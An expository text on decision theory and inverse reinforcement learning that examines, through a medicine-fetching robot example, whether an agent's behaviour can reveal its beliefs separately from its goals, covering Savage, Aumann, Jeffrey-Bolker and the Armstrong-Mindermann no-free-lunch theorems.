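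Suppose the medicine robot has credence 0.8 that the medicine is on the right and 0.2 that it is on the left. It gives a dose the value 1 from either cupboard, and an empty cupboard 0. Setting k to 0.625 for the right and 2.5 for the left changes the credences to 0.5 and 0.5 and the values to 1.6 and 0.4. Going right is still worth 0.8, and going left 0.2. Other choices of k give more extreme combinations:

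| Credence in right, left | Value of a dose on the right, left | Products |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2 | 1, 1 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | 8, 0.22 | 0.8, 0.2 |

If the medicine is on the left, the first row gives a false-belief reading of the robot's trip to the right. The last row comes close to a wrong-goal reading, because the robot is fairly sure where the medicine is but values a dose from the right-hand cupboard 36 times as much as one from the left.

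All the robots listed in the table want medicine, unlike a robot that only wants to stand at the right-hand cupboard. We don't yet know how much the medicine's location matters to them.

New evidence does not help tell the robots apart if they all interpret it in the same way. Suppose each sees the earlier example's camera image of medicine on the left, which multiplies the weight on the right by 0.01 and the weight on the left by 0.95. For the first robot, going right now scores 0.8 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.008 and going left scores 0.2 × 0.95 × 1 = 0.19. For the second, the scores are 0.5 × 0.01 × 1.6 = 0.008 and 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.19. The third gets the same scores, so they all go left.

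### The man with a sick wife

The economist Robert Aumann raised the best-known objection to state-independence in a letter to Savage of 8 January 1971, which Jacques Drèze printed in a 1987 collection. In Aumann's example, a man whose beloved wife faces a dangerous operation gives her an even chance of surviving. He would still rather bet $100 on her survival than on a fair coin, because money would mean little to him without her. An observer who assumed that $100 is worth the same to him either way would wrongly conclude that he thinks she is more likely to survive than die. In Baccelli's version, the husband is a surgeon, and his wife wants to infer his expert opinion from his bets before she decides whether to have the operation.

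Baccelli considers several ways the husband might react to her death, some of which an observer could detect because his choices would violate Savage's axioms. Suppose he would become more cautious, so that x dollars are worth x to him if she lives but only √x if she dies. He can bet on her death, to which he gives a probability of 0.5, or on an event that has a probability of 0.1 and can happen only if she lives. For a prize of $100, he prefers the bet on the less likely event, which is worth 0.1 × 100 = 10 to him, while the bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5. For a prize of $9, the values are 0.9 and 1.5, so he prefers the bet on her death. This change of preference with the size of the prize violates Savage's fourth axiom. An observer who sees it can tell that his bets are not a reliable guide to his beliefs.

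But if every dollar would be worth half as much to the husband after his wife's death, he violates none of the axioms. A dollar paid if she survives is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to him, and a dollar paid if she dies is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Savage's method therefore assigns her survival a probability of 2/3, although he believes it is 1/2. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, the method assigns her survival a probability of 1.

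The error can be much larger. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) describes a woman who gives her paralysed husband a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An observer who assumed state-independent utility would put her credence at 90%. An error of that size implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. The husband's employer wants to use her belief as its estimate and will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, so it would extend the contract if it relied on the observer's figure, but not if it knew her actual belief.

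Savage replied to Aumann that such examples describe the consequences too thinly. The husband is choosing among consequences such as "$100 and my wife has died," not just sums of money. Once the description includes everything he cares about, each consequence has a single value. But because Savage's theory attaches every consequence to every state, these fuller descriptions lead to some strange combinations. Savage was willing to speak, for example, of being hanged without any harm to his health or reputation. He admitted that the difficulties were serious but was prepared to live with them until someone found a better theory.

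Baccelli objects that the husband would have to rank impossible acts, such as one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even when the operation fails. The reply also excludes state-dependent utility by definition, although insurance economists routinely assume that the value of money to people can depend on their health. For the robot, the fuller consequences would be "a dose from the right-hand cupboard" and "a dose from the left-hand cupboard." Those are the right consequences to compare if the developers want to know whether location matters to the robot. But its bets on where the medicine is cannot show which dose it prefers, since neither is available in both states.

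Even an observer who insists on state-independence has to decide which outcomes have a constant value. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed this in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) with prizes in dollars and yen. In a simplified version of their example, tomorrow's exchange rate will be either 100 or 150 yen to the dollar, and a trader is equally willing to bet on either rate for a prize of one dollar. If a dollar is worth the same to the trader at both rates, the trader thinks they are equally likely. If the prize is instead 100 yen, which buys a dollar at the first rate but only 67 cents at the second, the trader prefers to bet on the first rate. An observer who treats yen as constant in value would therefore infer credences of 0.6 and 0.4.

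An observer who offered bets in both currencies would notice that the trader's bets depend on which currency is the prize, which an observer using only one currency would miss. The observer could infer that at least one currency varies in value, but not which one. Investigators who reward the robot with doses of medicine or with battery charge face the same problem.

### Evidence beyond ordinary choices

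Some decision theorists are content with the products p(s) × u(s, x), because these are enough to predict many choices. The developers could use these products to predict where the robot will go, but not to determine whether to repair its beliefs or its goal. *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1991) proposes axioms within Savage's framework that let utility depend on events, and the resulting probabilities are not unique.

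Karni's other proposals therefore bring in more evidence. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Karni, Schmeidler and Vind, 1983) uses the preferences an agent would have if the states had certain hypothetical probabilities, and requires these to be consistent with its actual preferences. Baccelli explains how a related theorem separates belief from desire. The observer first derives the products of credence and utility from the agent's ordinary preferences. The agent then ranks lotteries that have stated probabilities and whose prizes are complete outcomes, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded." The agent's own credences don't affect this ranking, so it reveals the agent's utilities. Dividing each product by the matching utility gives the credence.

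In the cupboard example, the products of credence and value are 0.8 for the right and 0.2 for the left. If the second ranking shows that the robot values a dose at 1.6 on the right and 0.4 on the left, its credences are 0.8 / 1.6 = 0.5 and 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5. If it values both doses equally, its credences are 0.8 and 0.2. The method can also distinguish a husband who thinks his wife's death is impossible from one who would care about nothing after she died, though it cannot measure the second man's credence in her death.

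The drawback is that no actual choice could reveal some of these preferences. Baccelli points out that an agent chooses with the beliefs it has, never between options that each come with a different set of beliefs. He concludes that any complete solution must use preferences that choices can't reveal. An investigator would have to ask the robot about them and rely on its answers.

Another approach, which Drèze began in 1961 and Karni later developed, uses actions that affect which state occurs. Suppose the robot can choose which cupboard to stock and will later fetch the medicine from there. If it values doses equally in both places, it will have no preference between the cupboards. If it values them at 1.6 on the right and 0.4 on the left, it will stock the right-hand cupboard, even if that takes some extra effort. The rescaling no longer preserves the robot's preferences, because its choice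 now determines the state.

Baccelli objects that this approach does not work when the agent cannot influence the event, as the husband cannot influence his wife's operation. An agent's influence over an event can also distort bets on it. An archer who will win $100 for missing a target has a reason to miss on purpose, however good he thinks his aim is. Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2018), in *States and Eventualities*, argue that decision theory implicitly treats states as independent of how anyone observes the agent's preferences, which limits how well it can measure beliefs from choices. Still, developers control a robot's surroundings far more than anyone controls an operation. They could run the stocking test, provided the robot understood that stocking a cupboard determines where the medicine will be.

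### Ramsey without a neutral coin

Ramsey's method needs an ethically neutral proposition. Bradley thought that some propositions come close enough, but Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, argues that none even comes close under Bradley's definition. For example, the claim "either a coin will land heads and you will receive $100,000, or it will land tails and you will get a kick in the shins" is compatible with either result. But how much you value the claim's being true depends heavily on the result, since with heads you get $100,000 and with tails you get a kick. You can construct a similar claim for any proposition that could be either true or false.

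Elliott solves this by exchanging prizes of equal value rather than the same two prizes. Say an agent values an umbrella in the rain at 9, a picnic in dry weather at 9, and nothing at 0 in any weather. One bet yields the umbrella if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. The other yields nothing if it rains and the picnic if it stays dry. If q is the agent's credence in rain, the bets are worth 9q and 9(1 − q), which are equal only when q is one half. Indifference between the bets therefore shows that the agent's credence in rain is one half, even though the agent cares about the weather.

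The rest of the procedure resembles Ramsey's. Elliott proves that if the preferences satisfy his axioms and each credence comes out the same whichever prizes the observer uses, the credences are unique and the utilities are unique up to scale. The credences need not obey the laws of probability, so an agent could be more confident of a specific claim than of a broader claim that follows from it. Elliott is inclined to count this as an advantage, since ordinary people's credences probably do not obey those laws either.

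However, the observer must already know that the agent finds a rainy world with an umbrella exactly as good as a dry world with a picnic. Elliott's outcomes are whole possible worlds, and the agent ranks them directly. That ranking rules out the rescaling, because dividing the utilities of all the rainy worlds by some number would change how they compare with the dry ones. But nobody can offer the agent a choice of weather, so the theorem relies on much the same kind of evidence as Karni's hypothetical preferences. Baccelli is more dismissive of Ramsey's approach in general, arguing that it either cannot express the problem of state-dependent utility or suffers from it.

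### The Bolker-Jeffrey transformation

In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), Richard Jeffrey avoided impossible acts by having the agent rank propositions. An agent prefers one proposition to another if it would rather learn that the first is true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each is if the proposition is true. Ethan Bolker supplied the mathematics, which showed that preferences of this kind usually don't fully determine either the probability function or the desirability function.

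Give a proposition that is certain to be true a desirability of 0. Apart from changes of zero and unit, the alternative representations then have this form:

P′(X) = P(X) × (1 + c × des(X))
des′(X) = des(X) / (1 + c × des(X))

The number c can take any value that keeps 1 + c × des(X) positive for every proposition X. The new desirability increases with the old one, so the ranking of propositions stays the same.

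Suppose the robot has credence 0.5 that the medicine is in the right cupboard and 0.5 that it is in the left, and assigns these possibilities desirabilities of 1 and −1. With c = 0.6, the credences become 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The desirabilities become 1 / 1.6 = 0.625 and −1 / 0.4 = −2.5. An undecided robot therefore has the same preferences as one that is confident the medicine is on the right and would strongly dislike finding out that it is on the left.

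This leaves less freedom than Savage's framework, where k(s) could be any positive number for each state. Here the change in a proposition's probability depends only on its desirability, so two equally desirable propositions keep the same relative probability. Stronger desires also narrow the range of possible credences. In the example, c can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, which allows any credence strictly between 0 and 1. If some more specific possibilities had desirabilities of 10 and −10, c would have to stay between −0.1 and 0.1, which would keep the robot's credence in the right-hand cupboard between 0.45 and 0.55.

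If desirability has no upper or lower limit, c must be 0, which makes the probabilities unique and the desirabilities unique up to scale. But developers have no obvious reason to assume that a robot's desires are unlimited, and Savage's own axioms imply that utility is bounded. James Joyce's *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) instead supplements preferences with the agent's judgements about which of two propositions is more likely. Elliott notes that with enough of these judgements, an observer could measure credences without considering preferences.

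### Whether the representation describes the agent

Even if only one probability function fits the agent's preferences, the agent might not have those credences. Lyle Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief*, replaced each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so that strength of belief runs from 1 to 10. Credences of 0.8 and 0.2 become 8.2 and 2.8, which do not obey the laws of probability whatever unit is used. The agent's preferences stay the same if it weights each utility by b − 1 instead of b. Preferences alone therefore cannot show that an agent's beliefs are probabilities, or that it maximizes expected utility.

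Zynda's alternative matters less for diagnosing a failure than the rescaling by states. His alternative doesn't change the robot's utilities, and the robot considers the right-hand cupboard more likely under both of his representations.

Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg objected more broadly in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2011) that representation theorems can't be used to explain what credences and utilities are or to justify maximizing expected utility. One difficulty is that people's preferences often violate the axioms. An observer could look for the coherent representation closest to someone's actual preferences, but that would make everyone's beliefs look coherent, even those of people who are confused.

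Many economists avoid the issue by treating preferences as summaries of choices, and probabilities and utilities as convenient summaries of preferences. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, thinks that even people who want psychological explanations should adopt this interpretation. The preferences in a formal model concern very specific outcomes, such as having coffee on a morning when you are not late and there is enough left for your flatmate. Ordinary explanations use simpler attitudes, such as wanting coffee, which we infer from the overall pattern of preferences. On this view, a utility function that fits the robot's choices is evidence about its goal, but not the goal itself.

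Thoma adds that economists still need to describe the options as the agent believes them to be. If they don't, a change of belief will look like an inconsistent preference. Suppose a robot goes right before it sees the medicine and left afterwards. Its preference seems to change if the options are described as "right" and "left," but not if they are described as "where the medicine probably is" and "where it probably isn't."

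### How much freedom remains

A coherent robot can therefore be hard to diagnose even if it plans well. If its products of probability and utility are 0.8 for the right and 0.2 for the left, it could have any credence q strictly between 0 and 1 that the medicine is on the right, as long as it values a dose there 4(1 − q)/q times as much as a dose on the left. Baccelli reaches a similar conclusion about Savage's theorem. Even when an agent satisfies all the axioms, its preferences establish only that it gives positive probability to each event that affects its choices, not that it thinks one event more likely than another.

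An investigator can narrow the range without assuming that location makes no difference to the robot. Suppose the robot values a dose from either cupboard at most twice as much as a dose from the other. Then 4(1 − q)/q lies between 0.5 and 2, so q lies between about 0.67 and 0.89. If the medicine is actually on the left, the robot was mistaken in thinking the right-hand cupboard more likely. To conclude that it correctly thought the left-hand cupboard more likely, the investigator would need reason to believe that it values a dose on the right more than four times as much as one on the left.

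## No-free-lunch theorems in reward inference

Savage's theorem applies to agents whose choices are perfectly coherent. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation, and computer scientists who want machines to learn what people want have to work from that behaviour. Their main method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set it out in 2000.

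Any algorithm for this has to assume something about how the agent chooses. It might assume that the agent always takes the best action. A common alternative, called Boltzmann rationality, is that better actions are more likely:

P(action) ∝ exp(value of action)

If going right is worth 2 and going left is worth 1, such an agent goes right about 73% of the time. This model allows for random slips but not systematic mistakes.

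*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An algorithm that assumes people make only random mistakes cannot determine whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. An algorithm that attributes the missed deadline to a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

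Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that an agent's biases and goal can't both be inferred from its behaviour alone. So we can't solve the problem by inferring the student's biases from the same behaviour we use to infer the goal.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

They describe an agent as a pair. The reward function R gives every action in every state a number from −1 to 1. The planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the agent's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. A pair is compatible with a policy π if:

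p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann give the observer more information than any real investigator would have. The observer knows how the environment works and what the agent would do in every state, so further observation would add nothing. The task is to infer the agent's planner p and reward function R from its policy π.

Their first theorem has two parts:

1. For any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
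2. For any planner p and any policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

A planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π proves the first part. The second part is true by definition, because a planner can produce a policy only if it maps some reward function to that policy.

The medicine robot's policy of going right is therefore compatible with wanting the medicine, wanting to be at the right-hand cupboard, or wanting to flood the kitchen. The proof is trivial, as the authors say themselves, but the theorem has a practical consequence for anyone using probabilities to infer a goal. To calculate how likely a policy is given a reward function, the investigator must average over planners:

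P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

The calculation can't start without P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing the behaviour.

Suppose the medicine has been moved from the right-hand cupboard to the left, and the robot goes right. The investigator initially thinks the robot is equally likely to want the medicine or the right-hand cupboard. Let m be the probability that the robot doesn't know about the move, whichever goal it has. A robot that wants the cupboard always goes right, while one that wants the medicine goes right only if it doesn't know about the move. The probability that the robot wants the cupboard, given that it went right, is therefore 1 / (1 + m). This is 0.99 if m = 0.01, which strongly supports the wrong-goal reading, but only 0.53 if m = 0.9. The conclusion about the robot's goal depends on what the investigator assumes about its beliefs.

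Rewards can be ambiguous even when an agent is perfectly rational, but observers can often reduce that ambiguity by watching the agent in more environments. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not work if the agent's rationality is also unknown.

### The cost of guessing wrong

An assistant that guesses someone's reward function and acts on the guess may perform badly under the true one. Its regret is the difference between the most reward it could have earned for that person and the reward it does earn. Armstrong and Mindermann note that for any policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half the largest regret possible across all policies and reward functions.

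Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which considers an agent that sees only a distorted version of its reward. Their proof pairs each reward function with its reverse. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the assistant acts for t steps, and its policy earns a total of G under R. Under the reversed function, 1 − R, it earns t − G. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under R. The regrets are then:

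Under R: M − G
Under 1 − R: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The regrets under R and its reverse add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. For example, if totals can range from 0 to 10 and the assistant earns 7, its regret is 3 under R but 7 under the reverse. Choosing the reward function with the widest range of totals gives the bound.

The bound describes the worst case, so a typical guess could be much better. It also wasn't new. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2018, where a reviewer of an earlier draft saw little novelty in this part and advised emphasizing the result about simplicity instead.

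### Three explanations that fit any policy

That result relies on three "degenerate" pairs, which explain a policy without saying anything useful about the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann construct each of them directly from the policy. For a robot that always goes right, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | What the pair implies about the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns "go right" for any reward function | 0 for everything | It wants nothing and goes right anyway |
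| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for going right, 0 for going left | It wants to do exactly what it does |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for going right, 0 for going left | It dislikes what it does and always chooses what it likes least |

The greedy pair resembles the wrong-goal reading only because this robot's policy is simple. Suppose another robot goes left when it sees medicine on the left, except when the hallway is dark. Its greedy reward function would give a point for going left in a lit hallway with the medicine in view, a point for going right in a dark one, and so on for every situation. This is a list of the robot's actions rather than a goal, and it wouldn't help predict what the robot would do after a repair.

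### False beliefs alone are enough

The planners in the table are strange, but assuming that the agent is rational would not be enough to identify its goal. If there is no limit on what it believes, a perfectly rational agent could have any goal and still behave as observed. The following construction, which is not from Armstrong and Mindermann, illustrates this.

Take any policy π and any reward function R that scores states, as long as the scores are not all the same. Let "best" be a state with the highest score and "worst" a state with the lowest. Now suppose the agent has this subjective model of how the world works:

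- In every state, the action that π recommends leads to "best".
- In every state, every other action leads to "worst".

An agent with this model expects to earn R(best) on every step if it follows π, and no policy could earn more. If it departs from π once, it expects to earn R(worst) on that step and at most R(best) afterwards. It therefore expects to lose at least R(best) − R(worst) by departing, which is greater than zero. The agent is rational, and π is the only optimal policy under its model.

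A robot that wants to give the patient medicine will turn right if it believes that turning right, and not left, leads to a delivery. A robot that wants to flood the kitchen will also turn right if it believes that doing so bursts a pipe. The rescaling in Savage's framework offset changes in credences with changes in utilities, but kept the results of each act fixed. Here the agent may be wrong about those results, so its behavior doesn't determine even the order of its preferences over outcomes.

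The agent must also keep its beliefs even when experience contradicts them. A robot that expects to find medicine in the cupboard on the right will eventually find that cupboard empty. The construction still works if each state includes the full history, because the robot can believe after a hundred failures that the next trip will succeed. Ruling out such a robot requires an assumption like Lewis's principle of humanity.

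Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) ran into a similar problem in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* when they tried to infer people's false beliefs about how a control system responds. If they observed a person on only one task, they could explain any action by supposing that the person expected every action to lead straight to the target. They suggested observing the person on several tasks with known reward functions, so that one set of beliefs has to explain the behaviour on all of them. They also suggested assuming that people expect only results that some available action could really produce. Their algorithm can in principle infer beliefs when the rewards are unknown, but they found that the correct beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

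### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simpler one. This principle, Occam's razor, is enough to get around many other no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method of inference works without assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it fails for reward inference. They measure the complexity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

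Suppose the shortest program for any planner-reward pair compatible with the robot's policy is 10,000 bits long. Applying the planner to the reward function takes one short instruction, so a program for the policy needs to be only slightly longer. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as an indifferent planner, which ignores the reward function and follows the policy, and a reward of zero for everything. If all these steps add 20 bits, the degenerate pair needs at most 10,020 bits.

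This argument works for every policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language "c-reasonable" if it can do these conversions with at most c extra bits. They prove that in such a language, all three degenerate pairs are at most c bits more complex than the simplest compatible pair.

They also prove a result about opposite goals. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then:

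(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes at most c extra bits. So if the robot's behaviour fits a pair in which it plans competently and wants to deliver medicine, it also fits a pair that is almost as simple, in which the robot wants to withhold medicine and always does what serves that goal worst. Of the paper's pairs, this one is the most worrying for an assistant, because acting on the reversed reward function could mean doing the opposite of what the person wants.

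Neither proof shows that the intended pair loses. A standard simplicity prior halves the probability of a hypothesis for each extra bit, so a 20-bit advantage is worth about a million to one. If the intended pair happened to be the simplest by 20 bits, Occam's razor would select it easily. Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, that the pair people would consider reasonable is not close to the simplest. They present this as a conjecture and support it with three informal arguments:

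- A reasonable pair must specify the strength of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and this effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include that difference, while the degenerate pairs contain almost no information about bias.
- Judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even in one person over time. A reasonable pair therefore contains choices that the policy does not determine.
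- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple method for separating goals from biases.

The first argument shows that the intended pair is complicated, but the policy is complicated too. If people act by combining goals with a flawed way of planning, the shortest description of what they do might be one that specifies those goals and flaws. The second argument overcomes this objection only if a description of the policy leaves open which behaviour counts as a mistake. The third is weak evidence, since failing to find a short program doesn't mean that none exists. A NIPS reviewer called the corresponding assumption in the earlier draft strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in the authors' reply convincing.

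### Objections to the simplicity argument

Complexity depends on the programming language. As Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, someone could invent a language in which "0" stands for the intended pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. Switching between any two languages changes complexities by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so Armstrong and Mindermann rely on the intuition that it should express simple operations briefly. That seems fair, because anyone who designs a language to make human goals short has built into it a hidden assumption about what human goals are like.

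The same reviewer worried that the constant c might be large. If it is, a great many pairs are within c bits of the simplest, so being one of them means little. The authors give no upper limit for c, but they argue that the conversions are easy to program, since finding the action with the highest reward takes little more than a loop and a comparison.

Penalizing programs that run slowly would not rule out every degenerate pair. The greedy planner is slow because it has to check the policy once for every available action, but the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself, so it survives the penalty. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof of this and show that the other two pairs also survive if the planner can read the reward function's code. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair puts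 nearly all the complexity into one of them.

Requiring the planner and reward function to be similarly complex would exclude all three pairs. But an agent could be indifferent in half of its situations and greedy in the other half, which would spread the complexity more evenly between the two. An investigator who bans degenerate pairs one at a time can expect to find more.

The result matters even if its pairs seem artificial. The robot's behaviour doesn't rule out that it hates going right, so anyone who rejects this implausible idea must be relying on something other than the behaviour. The readings that matter most in practice are ordinary ones. The robot may want the right-hand cupboard, or it may have a false belief about the medicine. Simplicity is a poor guide to which is correct. The shortest description of a robot that always goes right doesn't mention medicine, so a preference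 for short descriptions would favour the wrong-goal reading even if the robot wanted the medicine and had a broken left camera.

In physics, too, different theories can fit all the data, since one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that ever happens. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post about the paper, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, but either would do for prediction. With goals, the choice matters because two accounts of the robot can predict exactly the same trips and still call for different repairs.

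### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that their theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observing behaviour alone. They call these "normative assumptions" because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, an investigator makes a normative assumption by assuming that a student who missed a deadline didn't want to miss it.

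The no-free-lunch result has been connected with David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. *The Specification Trap* (2025) similarly objects that inverse reinforcement learning treats facts about what people do as instructions for what an AI system should do. But the gap between someone's behaviour and what they want is different from the gap between what they want and what a machine ought to do. Only the first matters for diagnosing a failure, because an investigator can ask whether a robot wants the medicine without deciding whether it should want it.

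It is unclear how many normative assumptions are needed. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic one, developers label a few examples of preferences, beliefs and biases, and an algorithm generalizes from them well enough to understand psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels and learn the rest from them. In the pessimistic one, the categories are too entangled for this to work. For example, Armstrong thinks that the effect of irrelevant numbers on what people will pay is formally very close to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. An algorithm might then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large mistakes everywhere else. More text would not necessarily help, because an algorithm without the right categories may treat a psychology paper as just another example of human behavior.

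Armstrong also suggests that people find the task easy because they interpret others partly by imagining themselves in the same position, which helps much less with a robot.

One could also assume that apparent biases were sensible in the environment where humans evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this requires human goals to roughly match what evolution selected for, which they do not. The same weakness affects the assumption that the medicine robot wants whatever earned reward in training.

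### Testing the assumptions

Shah and colleagues tested several normative assumptions in simulations where they knew the true rewards. Their agents moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned well, some looked only a few steps ahead, and some had false beliefs about how likely they were to slip in the wrong direction. The researchers trained a neural network to imitate the agents' planning, then searched for the rewards that would make the network behave as the agents had.

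All versions assumed that an agent plans in the same way on similar tasks. This assumption alone cannot identify the reward function, because an agent that maximizes a reward function behaves identically on every task to one that minimizes its negative. The researchers therefore added one of two further assumptions. One version assumed that the agents were close to rational and initialized the network to imitate a perfect planner. The other used 7,000 examples with known rewards.

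The researchers scored each inferred reward function by the true reward a perfect planner would earn by following it, as a percentage of the maximum. On average, the version that started from a perfect planner scored 86.4%, and the version with known rewards scored 89.5%. Learning the planner and rewards together without starting from a perfect planner scored 2.6%.

Yet this last version predicted behaviour better. When the researchers moved the walls and left the rewards in place, it predicted 72.4% of a perfectly rational agent's actions, compared with 63.6% for the version with the near-rational start. An investigator who judged the two models by their predictions would have chosen the one with the useless reward function. That reward function scored the same, 2.6%, for all twelve kinds of agent. This suggests that the learned planner itself accounted for most of the agents' behaviour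 and left the reward function little to explain, much as the indifferent planner does.

Learning the planner had modest benefits. For a perfectly rational agent, an exact planning model recovered 98.1% of the reward, compared with 86.9% for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that learned planners lost more from inaccuracy than they gained by not assuming a particular bias. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this work, which learned the planner and rewards in separate steps, with Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis of learning both at once from a single stream of data. Their impossibility result does not apply when an investigator also has examples with known rewards.

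Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept that result and rely entirely on such examples. They train a network on behaviour from many tasks with known reward functions, so that it predicts the reward function directly from behaviour without modelling the planner. On the 2019 grid benchmark, their method did at least as well for every kind of agent as the earlier method that used known rewards.

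They also tested it on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks with 100 demonstrations each. In one test, the arm had to pick up an object and place it somewhere, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Robots trained by standard imitation methods made no progress. In another test, the demonstrator consistently reached for the wrong place, in extreme cases the mirror image of the goal. The method inferred the goal accurately because it had learned how the wrong place corresponded to the right one.

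Schwarzer and colleagues prove that with enough data and a sufficiently flexible network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by how probable each is given the behaviour. This is the best estimate in one sense, but it doesn't resolve ties. Suppose half the robots in the training data wanted the medicine but hadn't seen it moved, the other half wanted the right-hand cupboard, and all of them made the same trips. The method would return a reward function halfway between the two goals. The method also assumes that the new agent comes from the same population as the training examples, which replaces an assumption about how agents plan with one about which agents are alike.

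A false belief can make a goal easier to infer. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan show this in *Human irrationality* (2021) with an example of a person who must pass a hole to reach either of two rewards. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their choice does not reveal which they prefer. An overoptimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger one. But this helps only if the observer knows the person is overoptimistic. Schwarzer and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that assuming the wrong bias can lead to badly mistaken reward functions.

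### From people to trained agents

The theorems do not assume that the agent is human. Even if the developers knew what the medicine robot would do in every possible situation, including after seeing the medicine on the left, its policy would still be compatible with every reward function.

Trained agents differ from people in what an investigator can examine besides the policy. The theorems concern only the policy, and two agents with the same policy can work differently inside. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker player, Alice, who has a full house and must decide whether to call Bob's bet. Only one hand would let Bob win, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence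 that she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call because it is paired with a different belief about who is ahead.

If Alice were a program, an investigator could read her code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 0.5, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 0.5. That would show whether she is trying to win or lose, provided that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents it. Armstrong and Mindermann note that nobody has such labels for a human brain. Nobody has them for a trained neural network either, even though developers can read every number in it.

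Some designs make this easier. In the agent that Ngo and colleagues describe, one learned component predicts the results of actions and another scores them. An investigator could give the scoring component an accurate description of each outcome and compare the scores. If it scored delivering medicine above standing at an empty right-hand cupboard, the robot's trip to the right would probably be due to a bad prediction. This assumes that prediction and scoring are really separate. Training might have led the predictor to exaggerate the chance of finding medicine on the right, in which case part of what looks like a belief would be working as a preference.

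Developers also know the reward function they used in training, but it shows only what they wanted the medicine robot to learn, which may not be the goal it acquired. Shah and colleagues and Schwarzer and colleagues needed agents whose actual rewards were known, and they had them because they had programmed their simulated agents' goals. To build a comparable set of examples, the developers would need agents whose goals they knew without relying on the training reward, such as programs that search for the best plan under a reward function written into the code. They would then have to assume that the medicine robot's behaviour reflects its goal in the same way as these agents' behaviour does.

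## Identification results: which assumptions and data are enough

The no-free-lunch theorems apply when an agent may plan in any way. Economists usually assume much more about planning. In their models of dynamic discrete choice, in use since the 1980s, people repeatedly choose among a few options, plan ahead and pick whatever they expect to serve them best. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares these models with the ones computer scientists use to infer rewards. The two fields separately arrived at nearly the same equations and ran into the same difficulty in telling what an agent wants from what it believes.

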